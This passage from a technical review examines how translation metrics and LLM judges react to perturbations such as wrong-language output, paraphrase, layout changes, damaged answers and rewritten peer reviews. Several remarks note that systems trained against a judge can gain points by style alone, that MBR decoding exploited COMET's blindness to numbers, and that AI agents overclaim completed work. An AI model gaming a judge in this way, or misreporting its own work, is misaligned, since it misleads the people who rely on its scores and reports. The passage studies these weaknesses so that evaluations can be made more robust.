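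Resemblance to the Classical Chinese source probably doesn't explain why modern Chinese scores well, because the effect is strongest in the version of MetricX-24 that has no access to the source. The synthetic training data probably contributed, since none of its seven types consists of text in the wrong language. Juraska and colleagues took even the random words and unrelated sentences from the target language. This explains why MetricX-24 didn't learn to penalize the wrong language, but not why a missing space lowers the score more than the wrong language does. In the test by Knowles and colleagues described earlier, the metric always scored German above Spanish when the task called for German, so its penalty for the wrong language varies.

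xCOMET penalizes Chinese output heavily when it has a reference. Without one, it lowers its score about as much as for the acceptable variations.

Quinjica and colleagues find it interesting that COMET detects the Chinese output, since it is known to be weak at detecting output in the wrong language. The result is less surprising given that COMET-22 also scored Chinese far below Russian in Zouhar and colleagues' test, where Russian was the target language.

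COMET's reliance on the reference probably explains the large drop. Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026), in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, measured this reliance by keeping a good translation fixed and replacing either its source or its reference with one from another example. For Chinese–English, COMET's average score was 0.893 with the correct inputs, 0.853 with the wrong source and 0.429 with the wrong reference. Across all language pairs, replacing the reference changed the score more than ten times as much as replacing the source, and had the larger effect in 99.5 percent of examples. Similarly, removing the source from COMET changed its estimates for Classical Chinese very little.

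COMET's reliance on the reference helps it detect Chinese output, because a Chinese candidate looks very different from an English reference. It is a disadvantage when the reference contains only one of several valid interpretations. Gain and colleagues give the example "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", where "his" could refer to either man. If "his" refers to Mohan in the reference, a metric that relies on the reference will penalize a translation where it refers to Ravi, although the source allows both.

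Classical Chinese often creates this problem because English usually needs a subject where the source has none. Scholars have criticized some of Legge's translations for interpretive bias, so his choices aren't always the only defensible ones. Quinjica and colleagues compared each candidate with only one reference. Their acceptable variations include harmless changes to spacing and punctuation but not different, valid readings of the source, which would be a harder test of a metric's tolerance.

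### Older and later texts

Quinjica and colleagues also compared texts written up to the end of the Han dynasty in 220 AD with later ones, because written Chinese moved further from speech over time. The metrics' responses differed significantly between the two periods, but later texts make up only 6.4 percent of the data. COMET's standard error for wrong titles is 0.053 in the older texts and 0.579 in the later ones. The later figure is about what a single pair would give. The researchers rightly advise caution about this comparison.

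Modern Chinese idioms also test whether a metric recognizes a phrase taken in the wrong sense. *Evaluating LLMs on Chinese Idiom Translation* (2025) reports that existing metrics respond only moderately to altered idiom translations and agree poorly with human annotators. The researchers collected 900 annotated translations and trained Qwen2.5 language models to separate good idiom translations from bad ones. The best model reached an F1 of 0.68, averaged over the classes, which was better than every existing metric and a prompted GPT-4o, but it still made many mistakes.

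## Perturbation tests of language models used as judges

LLM judges such as GEMBA evaluate text by following a prompt that describes the task and usually includes a rubric, a list of criteria for the grades. The judge then gives a grade, passes or fails an answer, or picks the better of two. It can use a reference text but doesn't need one.

Users can give a language model judge a rubric that treats a wrong number as a worse error than a missing capital, which they can't do with a similarity metric such as BERTScore. But the judge's verdict may also depend on how the prompt is worded, how the criteria are ordered, or which of two answers comes first. And because the judge generates its verdict token by token, a second run on the same text can produce a different one. A verdict that changes after an edit may therefore have changed for some other reason, so a test has to start by measuring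 how often the verdict changes when the text doesn't.

### Flip rates on unchanged text

Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare answers from two models to 500 difficult coding and mathematics prompts. The judge read each pair in both orders, and Yorke averaged the two verdicts into a win, a tie or a loss. Yorke fixed the model version and set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, to zero. Still, pairs of identical runs disagreed on an average of 21.2 percent of the prompts.

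These changes barely affected the overall score, which was 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 in three runs, because they nearly canceled out. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved toward one model and 49 toward the other. Most of the changes were in close comparisons. Verdicts changed 43 percent of the time on prompts that the judge had scored as exact ties in a separate run, and about 5 percent of the time on those with a strong preference.

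Other judges have been more consistent. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared 50 pairs of answers ten times each and gave the same verdict all ten times for 80 percent of the pairs, with a mean flip rate of 6.4 percent. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge whether AI agents had admitted that their work was incomplete. Over eight repeats, it gave the same verdict every time in 91.1 percent of 774 cases, and 2.3 percent of individual verdicts differed from the majority.

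Some of these figures measure how often a run differs from the majority verdict, while others measure how often two runs differ from each other. If a judge chooses A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, a single run differs from the majority verdict 10 percent of the time, but two runs differ from each other 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18 percent of the time. The second rate can be up to twice the first, so the 2.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 could be about 4.6 percent by Yorke's measure, which is still far below 21.2 percent.

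A judge's consistency also depends on its instructions. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) summarizes earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95 percent of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70 percent of the time at temperature 1. Yorke's judge was less consistent at temperature 0 than the judges in those studies when it reasoned before answering. When it returned only a verdict, its flip rate was between 2.0 and 7.0 percent. But with the standard criteria, the share of ties also rose from 18.5 to 43.5 percent, so some of the added consistency came from calling more ties.

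Users can reduce the noise by running the judge several times and taking the majority verdict. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a mean flip rate of 13.6 percent and estimates that, on average, 11 runs are needed to match the majority verdict of 50 runs with 95 percent probability. But repetition doesn't correct a judge that is consistently wrong. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading, the judges' scores were highly repeatable, but each judge was too harsh or too lenient in its own way.

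### Separating the edit from the noise

Suppose a judge changes 20 percent of its verdicts after a paraphrase and 15 percent when nothing has changed. It would be wrong to attribute all 20 percent to the paraphrase. Yorke compares two versions of a test, A and B, by subtracting the average of their own flip rates:

excess = d(A, B) − ½ [d(A, A) + d(B, B)]

Here d is the share of items on which two runs disagree. Yorke applied this to changes in the judge's instructions. New criteria that put accuracy first changed 26.9 percent of verdicts. Rerunning the two sets of instructions unchanged flipped 21.2 and 19.3 percent of verdicts, respectively, so the excess over their average was only 6.7 points.

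The excess can make an effect look smaller than it is. If the judge gives verdict k with probability pₖ before the edit and qₖ after it, and the runs are independent, the expected excess for that item is

½ Σₖ (pₖ − qₖ)²

An edit that lowers the probability of a pass by 20 points, from 0.9 to 0.7, has an expected excess of only ½ (0.04 + 0.04), or 4 points. The formula also ignores direction, so it doesn't distinguish a judge that became harsher from one that became more lenient. With several runs per version, comparing the average verdicts directly is more informative. A paired test on average grades needs this correction less, because random flips add noise to the average but don't bias it.

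### Layout, paraphrase and length

The Judge Reliability Harness is a software library from the research organization RAND that generates perturbation tests for a given judge. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) used it in *Judge Reliability Harness* to test GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. In two of their benchmarks, HarmBench and FORTRESS, the judge decides whether an answer is harmful or helps with misuse. In the third, Persuade, the judge grades a school essay from 1 to 6.

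The harness changes the spacing or indentation of a text, paraphrases it, makes it longer or shorter without changing its content, or flips the label by rewriting the text so that the opposite verdict is correct. It also repeats the unchanged text. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that matched the expected one, averaged over the four judges.

| Version of the text | Persuade | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
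|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged, repeated | 37.5 | 68.2 | 83.3 |
| layout changed (three kinds) | 35.0–52.5 | 50.0–61.7 | 72.5–82.5 |
| paraphrased | 60.0 | 71.7 | 57.5 |
| made longer | 42.5 | 76.7 | 65.0 |
| label flipped | – | 63.3 | 50.0 |

Dev and colleagues conclude that changes in layout disrupt judges more than changes in wording do. Comparison with the results on unchanged text supports this only for HarmBench. On FORTRESS, paraphrasing did much more damage than layout changes. On Persuade, the judges agreed with the expected grade on only 37.5 percent of unchanged essays, so agreement of 35 or 40 percent after a change in spacing is no evidence that spacing matters. When the judges disagreed with the expected grade, they were mostly off by about a point, which this measure counts as a complete failure.

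The measure also compares each verdict with the expected answer instead of with the judge's own verdict on the original text, so a judge that was wrong both before and after the edit counts as sensitive to it. With about ten texts per test, one verdict changes a judge's result by roughly ten points.

Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *MAWILE*, separate these effects. Their tool first runs the judge several times on each unchanged item, then on edited versions. Some edits should not change the verdict, such as paraphrasing, reordering the criteria, or swapping two competing answers. Others should lower the grade, such as introducing a factual error, removing part of the answer, or adding a requirement that the answer doesn't meet. The table gives results in percent for edits that the language model Kimi K3 generated.

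| Task | Judge | Flips when repeated | Flips after harmless edits | Damage detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grading conversations from 1 to 10 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 3.2 | 5.7 | 65.4 |
| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4.0 | 12.2 | 68.9 |
| | Gemma 3 4B | 0.1 | 2.4 | 53.0 |
| choosing between two search answers | GPT-5.6 Luna | 5.2 | 10.5 | – |
| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.6 | 8.1 | – |
| | Gemma 3 4B | 0.4 | 13.8 | – |
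| passing or failing math solutions | GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.1 | 0.7 | 54.9 |
| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.3 | 0.6 | 67.6 |
| | Gemma 3 4B | 0.4 | 3.6 | 9.2 |

Hassell and colleagues had Gemma 3 4B, a small model, choose between two search answers. It almost never changed its choice when they repeated the question, but it changed 13.8 percent of its choices after harmless edits. A judge that is consistent when a question is repeated may therefore still react to irrelevant changes. For GPT-5.6 Luna, about half of the changed judgments on the first two tasks could be ordinary noise.

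Edits to the instructions sometimes affected verdicts more than edits to the text. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash graded conversations, reordering the rubric's criteria changed 15.9 percent of its verdicts, and one conversation's average grade fell from 9.5 to 2.0. Similarity metrics cannot fail this way because they have no rubric.

### Damaged answers

The detection rates in the last column are low compared with DEMETR, where BERTScore ranked 98 percent of pairs correctly. But DEMETR counted any drop in score as correct, and its metrics used a continuous scale and had a reference to compare against. A judge that gives whole grades can detect an error and still give the answer an 8.

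In the conversation task, any decrease in the grade counted as detecting an error, but a harmless edit could change the grade by a full point without counting as a flip, so some of the detections may be noise. The task may also undercount detections. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was credited with detecting none of the formatting errors, perhaps because it treated them as too minor to affect the grade.

Gemma's result on the math solutions is harder to excuse because the model agreed with the correct verdict on 90.8 percent of the original solutions but detected only 9.2 percent of the damaged ones. If most of the original solutions were correct, a judge could reach that accuracy by passing nearly all of them. High accuracy can hide missed errors, just as a high correlation can hide missed negations, and only a test with damaged texts reveals them.

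The label flips in the Judge Reliability Harness are a more severe perturbation because they reverse the correct verdict. On FORTRESS, the judges got only half of these cases right, no better than guessing on a yes-or-no question. In another test, Dev and colleagues inserted violations into transcripts of AI agents. Three of the judges identified 14 of the 16 violations, and Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet in this test, identified 11.

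*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) tested whether a judge's ability to detect damaged answers depends on their language. A program damaged good answers by cutting off the end, shuffling the sentences, altering numbers, dropping names, or adding repeated sentences. The judge, a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B, received the original and damaged answers together, in both orders. All figures are percentages, and accuracy excludes ties.

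| Language | Accuracy | Padded answer preferred | Same verdict in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.5 | 7.5 | 63.0 |
| Hindi | 83.5 | 25.0 | 67.0 |
| Arabic | 77.0 | 17.5 | 64.0 |
| Swahili | 66.0 | 17.5 | 48.0 |

The judge's low consistency in Swahili looks more like frequent guessing than a strong preference for one position. KC concludes that the verdict depends more on which answer comes first than on which is better, but a strong preference would make the original win far more often in the favored position, and the difference was only 8 percentage points. A judge that chose correctly 66 percent of the time, independently in each order, would give the same verdict in 0.66² + 0.34² = 55 percent of cases, which isn't far from the 48 percent found. Repeating comparisons in the same order would have settled the question, but KC didn't do this.

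The judge usually rejected padding, whereas BARTScore often rose as He and colleagues added more repetition. The comparison is loose because the padding here consists of whole sentences and the judge was given the original alongside it. The judge test also used only ten original answers per language. KC pools the results for the other four edits, so they don't show whether the judge detected a wrong number.

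Detecting an error is easier than judging how many errors there are. In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) produced five versions of the answer to each of 100 questions, from a correct paraphrase to one in which most of the facts were wrong. A perfect grader would have a Kendall correlation of −1 between its score and the level of error. Six open models used as judges reached −0.70 to −0.86, even with the correct answer as a reference.

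Systems that split each answer into claims and checked each one reached −0.94 to −0.96. The best comparison is Llama 3.3 70B, which scored −0.86 as a judge and −0.94 when it only split the answer into claims for a smaller model to check. The test somewhat favors this method, because each level changes more individual facts than the last and the claim-based systems count correct facts. Still, the difference suggests that a judge's single overall grade loses information the model could have used.

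A judge can also fail to apply the criterion it was given. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the grading criterion for 1,000 medical conversations without changing the answers. The judge reversed its verdict in only 16.8 percent of cases for answers from Gemma and 32.2 percent for answers from LLaMA. Some of the unchanged verdicts may be correct, because if a criterion changes from "recommends seeing a doctor" to "advises against seeing a doctor", an answer that does neither fails both. But such cases would have to be very common to explain the whole result.

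### Edits written by other models

People can check every pair when the edits are short, as in DEMETR. Many tests of judges rewrite whole answers, usually with another language model. If the rewriting model changes the meaning by mistake, a judge that detects the change will appear oversensitive. If it fails to introduce the intended error, a judge that correctly keeps its verdict will appear to have missed an error.

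*perturber* (2026), a service that generates edits meant to be harmless, gives a rough idea of how often such edits change the meaning. Llama 3.3 70B compared 313 edited texts with their originals, and edit distance was used to check that the text had changed. Formatting changes always kept the meaning (a score of 1.00), but single-word changes scored only 0.74. If a quarter of supposedly harmless edits change the meaning, and half of those changes should affect the verdict, even a perfect judge would change about 13 percent of its verdicts. That is close to the highest flip rate for harmless edits in the MAWILE table, 13.8 percent.

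MAWILE reduces this risk by having a separate model reject edits that don't meet their description. The results still depend on which model writes the edits. Switching from Kimi K3 to Qwen 3.8 Max changed the flip rate for harmless edits by an average of 0.5 points, but the detection rate for damage by 7.5 points. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the math solutions, detection fell from 67.6 to 48.6 percent. A detection rate therefore depends partly on how obvious the editing model made the errors.

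In the Judge Reliability Harness, GPT-4o mini wrote most of the edits, and Gemini 3 Pro checked them before a person reviewed them. The reviewer changed nothing in three of the benchmarks but corrected 14 of the 16 agent transcripts with inserted violations, mainly because safety training made the editing model less likely to write violations. The same effect may have weakened the label flips on FORTRESS, which also deal with dangerous requests, and this would explain part of the judges' poor result there.

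Gharsallah and colleagues instead had two evaluators compare errors written by the model with errors written by an expert, without knowing which was which. In 82.5 percent of 80 comparisons, neither version was preferred. The evaluators agreed little more often than they would by chance, so this is better evidence that the model's errors were acceptable than that they were the same as an expert's.

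BabelJudge makes its edits with fixed rules instead of a language model, on the assumption that the original answer is then always better than the edited one. The rules can also fail, and the two answers may then be nearly identical. A text without digits has no numbers to alter, and the program finds names by their capital letters, which Hindi and Arabic don't have.

### Rewriting a peer review without changing its content

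In *Judging a Review by its Cover*, Amirshahi, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges reward polished writing. They used 674 human-written reviews of papers at two machine learning conferences, and 4,044 rewrites in which language models had changed the wording but kept the content. GPT-5-mini scored the originals and rewrites on 29 measures of quality from four existing systems. The researchers had removed measures of style and clarity, so all 29 are supposed to measure a review's content.

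Three graduate students checked the rewrites in a sample of 50 pairs, with two students judging each pair. In 94 percent of their judgments, they found that the original and the rewrite contained essentially the same feedback for the paper's author.

The researchers ran a Wilcoxon test and an equivalence test on the score changes. Twenty-three measures changed significantly and failed the equivalence test, and only six were stable. The table shows some of the average changes.

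| Measure | System | Scale | Average change | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| comprehensiveness | RottenReviews | 0–5 | +0.383 | no |
| constructiveness | RottenReviews | 0–5 | +0.311 | no |
| relevance | RottenReviews | 0–5 | +0.012 | no |
| overall depth | ReviewEval | 0–1 | +0.058 | no |
| actionability | ReviewEval | 0–1 | +0.001 | yes |
| number of insights | ReviewEval | no maximum | −0.356 | yes |
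| share of criticism | REMOR | 0–1 | +0.017 | yes |
| analytical depth | ScholarPeer | 1–10 | −1.192 | no |

The stable measures mostly count or locate specific things, such as insights or criticisms. Measures of broad qualities, such as comprehensiveness, changed much more. This resembles the result for factual errors, where checking separate claims worked better than giving one overall grade.

ScholarPeer's scores fell while most others rose. ScholarPeer compares each review with a human-written one, and Amirshahi and colleagues suspect that rewritten reviews lose points because they resemble the human text less. If so, giving a judge a reference can make it reward resemblance to that reference, which is the main fault of similarity metrics.

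The count of 23 is probably too high. The margin for a negligible change was 0.2 standard deviations of the score differences, so it was narrowest for the measures whose differences varied least. Relevance failed with a change of 0.012 on a five-point scale, which is too small to notice. The number of insights passed with a change of 0.356 because its differences varied enough to give a margin of 0.915. Random variation between a judge's runs also widens the margin, and the study did not measure that variation by rescoring unchanged reviews.

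Some of the changes may not be mistakes, since a politer version of the same criticism may be more constructive. That argument doesn't apply to the large shifts in comprehensiveness and analytical depth. The choice of judge isn't the main cause, since using Gemini 2.5 Flash led to the same classification for 24 of the 29 measures.

### The same edits for BLEU, BERTScore and judges

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, compared judges directly with the older metrics on seven datasets of peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. Every evaluator had a reference. The first columns of the table show the correlation with human ratings on the four datasets that included such ratings. The last two show how often a judge failed to lower its score for a damaged text, and how often it raised its score for a text rewritten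 without new information.

| Evaluator | Peer reviews, set 1 | Peer reviews, set 2 | Summaries | Medical answers | Damage missed (of 37) | Rewriting rewarded (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | −0.33 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.13 | – | – |
| BERTScore | −0.13 | −0.06 | 0.25 | 0.17 | – | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 10 | 26 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 5 | 19 |
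| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 5 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 4 | 18 |

The judges agreed with people much better than BLEU and BERTScore did, but most kinds of rewriting raised their scores. Xu and colleagues ran the same edits on BLEU and BERTScore too. These are the average changes for the first set of peer reviews, in standard deviations:

| Edit | BLEU | BERTScore | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
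|---|---|---|---|---|
| overall verdict reversed | +0.63 | −0.06 | −1.09 | −0.99 |
| every other sentence deleted | −0.19 | +0.05 | −0.43 | −0.43 |
| shortened severely | −2.18 | +0.19 | −0.18 | −0.39 |
| rephrased | +0.68 | −0.02 | +0.09 | +0.13 |

Reversing a review's verdict lowered both judges' scores by about a standard deviation, several times as much as rephrasing raised them. This difference is some of the clearest evidence that judges respond to meaning. BERTScore hardly changed after any of the edits. BLEU rose by nearly the same amount after a reversal as after a rephrasing, so the new wording or length probably caused both increases.

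*SLS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for summaries of software incidents, found an even larger difference. Claude Opus 4.6 rephrased 90 reference summaries, and the results had a word overlap of 0.56 with the originals. Other versions changed the substance but kept the structure and most of the words, for an overlap of 0.87. Two judges gave the rephrased summaries an average of 0.99 and the altered ones 0.17. However, the altered summaries contained more than one small change, and people checked only ten of the rephrasings. In Cao's tests, by contrast, embedding models often placed a negated sentence closer to the original than a paraphrase.

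The judges' remaining weakness is smaller but more consistent. Xu and colleagues had a language model rewrite texts to sound more cautious, more extreme, or just different. On the first set of peer reviews, each kind of rewrite raised the scores Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave by 0.13 standard deviations. For GPT-5-mini, the increases were 0.12, 0.11 and 0.09. The judges seem to reward the way a language model writes rather than confidence, since even the cautious rewrites scored higher. This fits the results for rewritten peer reviews.

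An increase of 0.13 is unimportant in a single comparison between two systems that write similarly. It matters more when a developer uses the judge to select or train a system, because the system can easily gain points repeatedly without improving its content. MBR decoding similarly exploited COMET's insensitivity to differences in numbers.

One of the tests may be unfair to the judges. It uses "surface reports", which are new texts that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote from limited information, such as the opening of a news article or only the question. Xu and colleagues count these texts as damaged, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored them 1.18 standard deviations higher than the original medical answers, and GPT-5-mini scored them 1.01 higher. A capable model may need only the question to write a good medical answer, so its answer could be better than the original. The two Claude judges may also have given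 higher scores to text from their own model family, as BART did in earlier tests, but that wouldn't explain GPT-5-mini's scores.

### Scoring shared information

Xu and colleagues propose to measure how much information a candidate shares with its reference. Their theory rests on mutual information, which is high when knowing one text helps a lot in predicting the other. Its useful property is that processing a text can't add to it. If X is the candidate, Y the reference and σ any rewriting that uses no further knowledge of Y, then

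I(σ(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

A metric that measured mutual information exactly could therefore never reward rewriting on average. Nobody can compute it exactly for texts, so the researchers estimate it in several ways. The most successful version splits the reference into separate claims and asks Claude Haiku 4.5 whether the candidate supports each one. It then does the same with references for other, unrelated tasks. In simplified form, the score is

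share of the reference's claims supported − share of unrelated claims supported

If a review supports four of the five claims in its own reference and one of the five in an unrelated reference, it scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Vague praise that fits any paper raises both shares, so it doesn't improve the score.

Rewriting did not significantly raise this metric's score in any of the 30 tests, and the metric detected all but 3 of the 37 kinds of damage. When the same model was used as an ordinary judge, rewriting raised its scores in 20 of the 30 tests. Because the model is the same, the improvement must come from asking it a narrower question.

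Passing the rewriting tests isn't enough by itself, because a metric passes whenever its score doesn't rise significantly. Another version, which checks only whether two whole texts describe the same thing, also passed all 30, but it is insensitive to many changes, good or bad, and missed 15 kinds of damage. The version based on claims is more convincing because it reacts to damage. For example, its score fell by 0.84 standard deviations when the verdict of a peer review was reversed.

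The theory doesn't predict that drop. If someone swapped "accept" and "reject" in every review, a reader who knew about the swap could recover the originals, so the mutual information would be unchanged. The score falls because the model checks whether the candidate agrees with each claim. The guarantee against manipulation also weakens as the error in the estimate grows. If the estimate can be off by ε, rewriting can raise the average score by up to 2ε, and ε has to cover kinds of rewriting that nobody has tested.

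The metric agrees less with human ratings than the judges do. Its correlations on the four datasets were 0.20, 0.47, 0.21 and 0.23, compared with 0.54, 0.63, 0.48 and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. It also needs a reference and many more calls to the model. Its formula doesn't penalize false statements that the candidate adds unless they contradict a claim in the reference, a weakness it shares with BERTScore's recall. Xu and colleagues used a fixed list of manipulations and recommend testing next against an adversary that searches for new ones.
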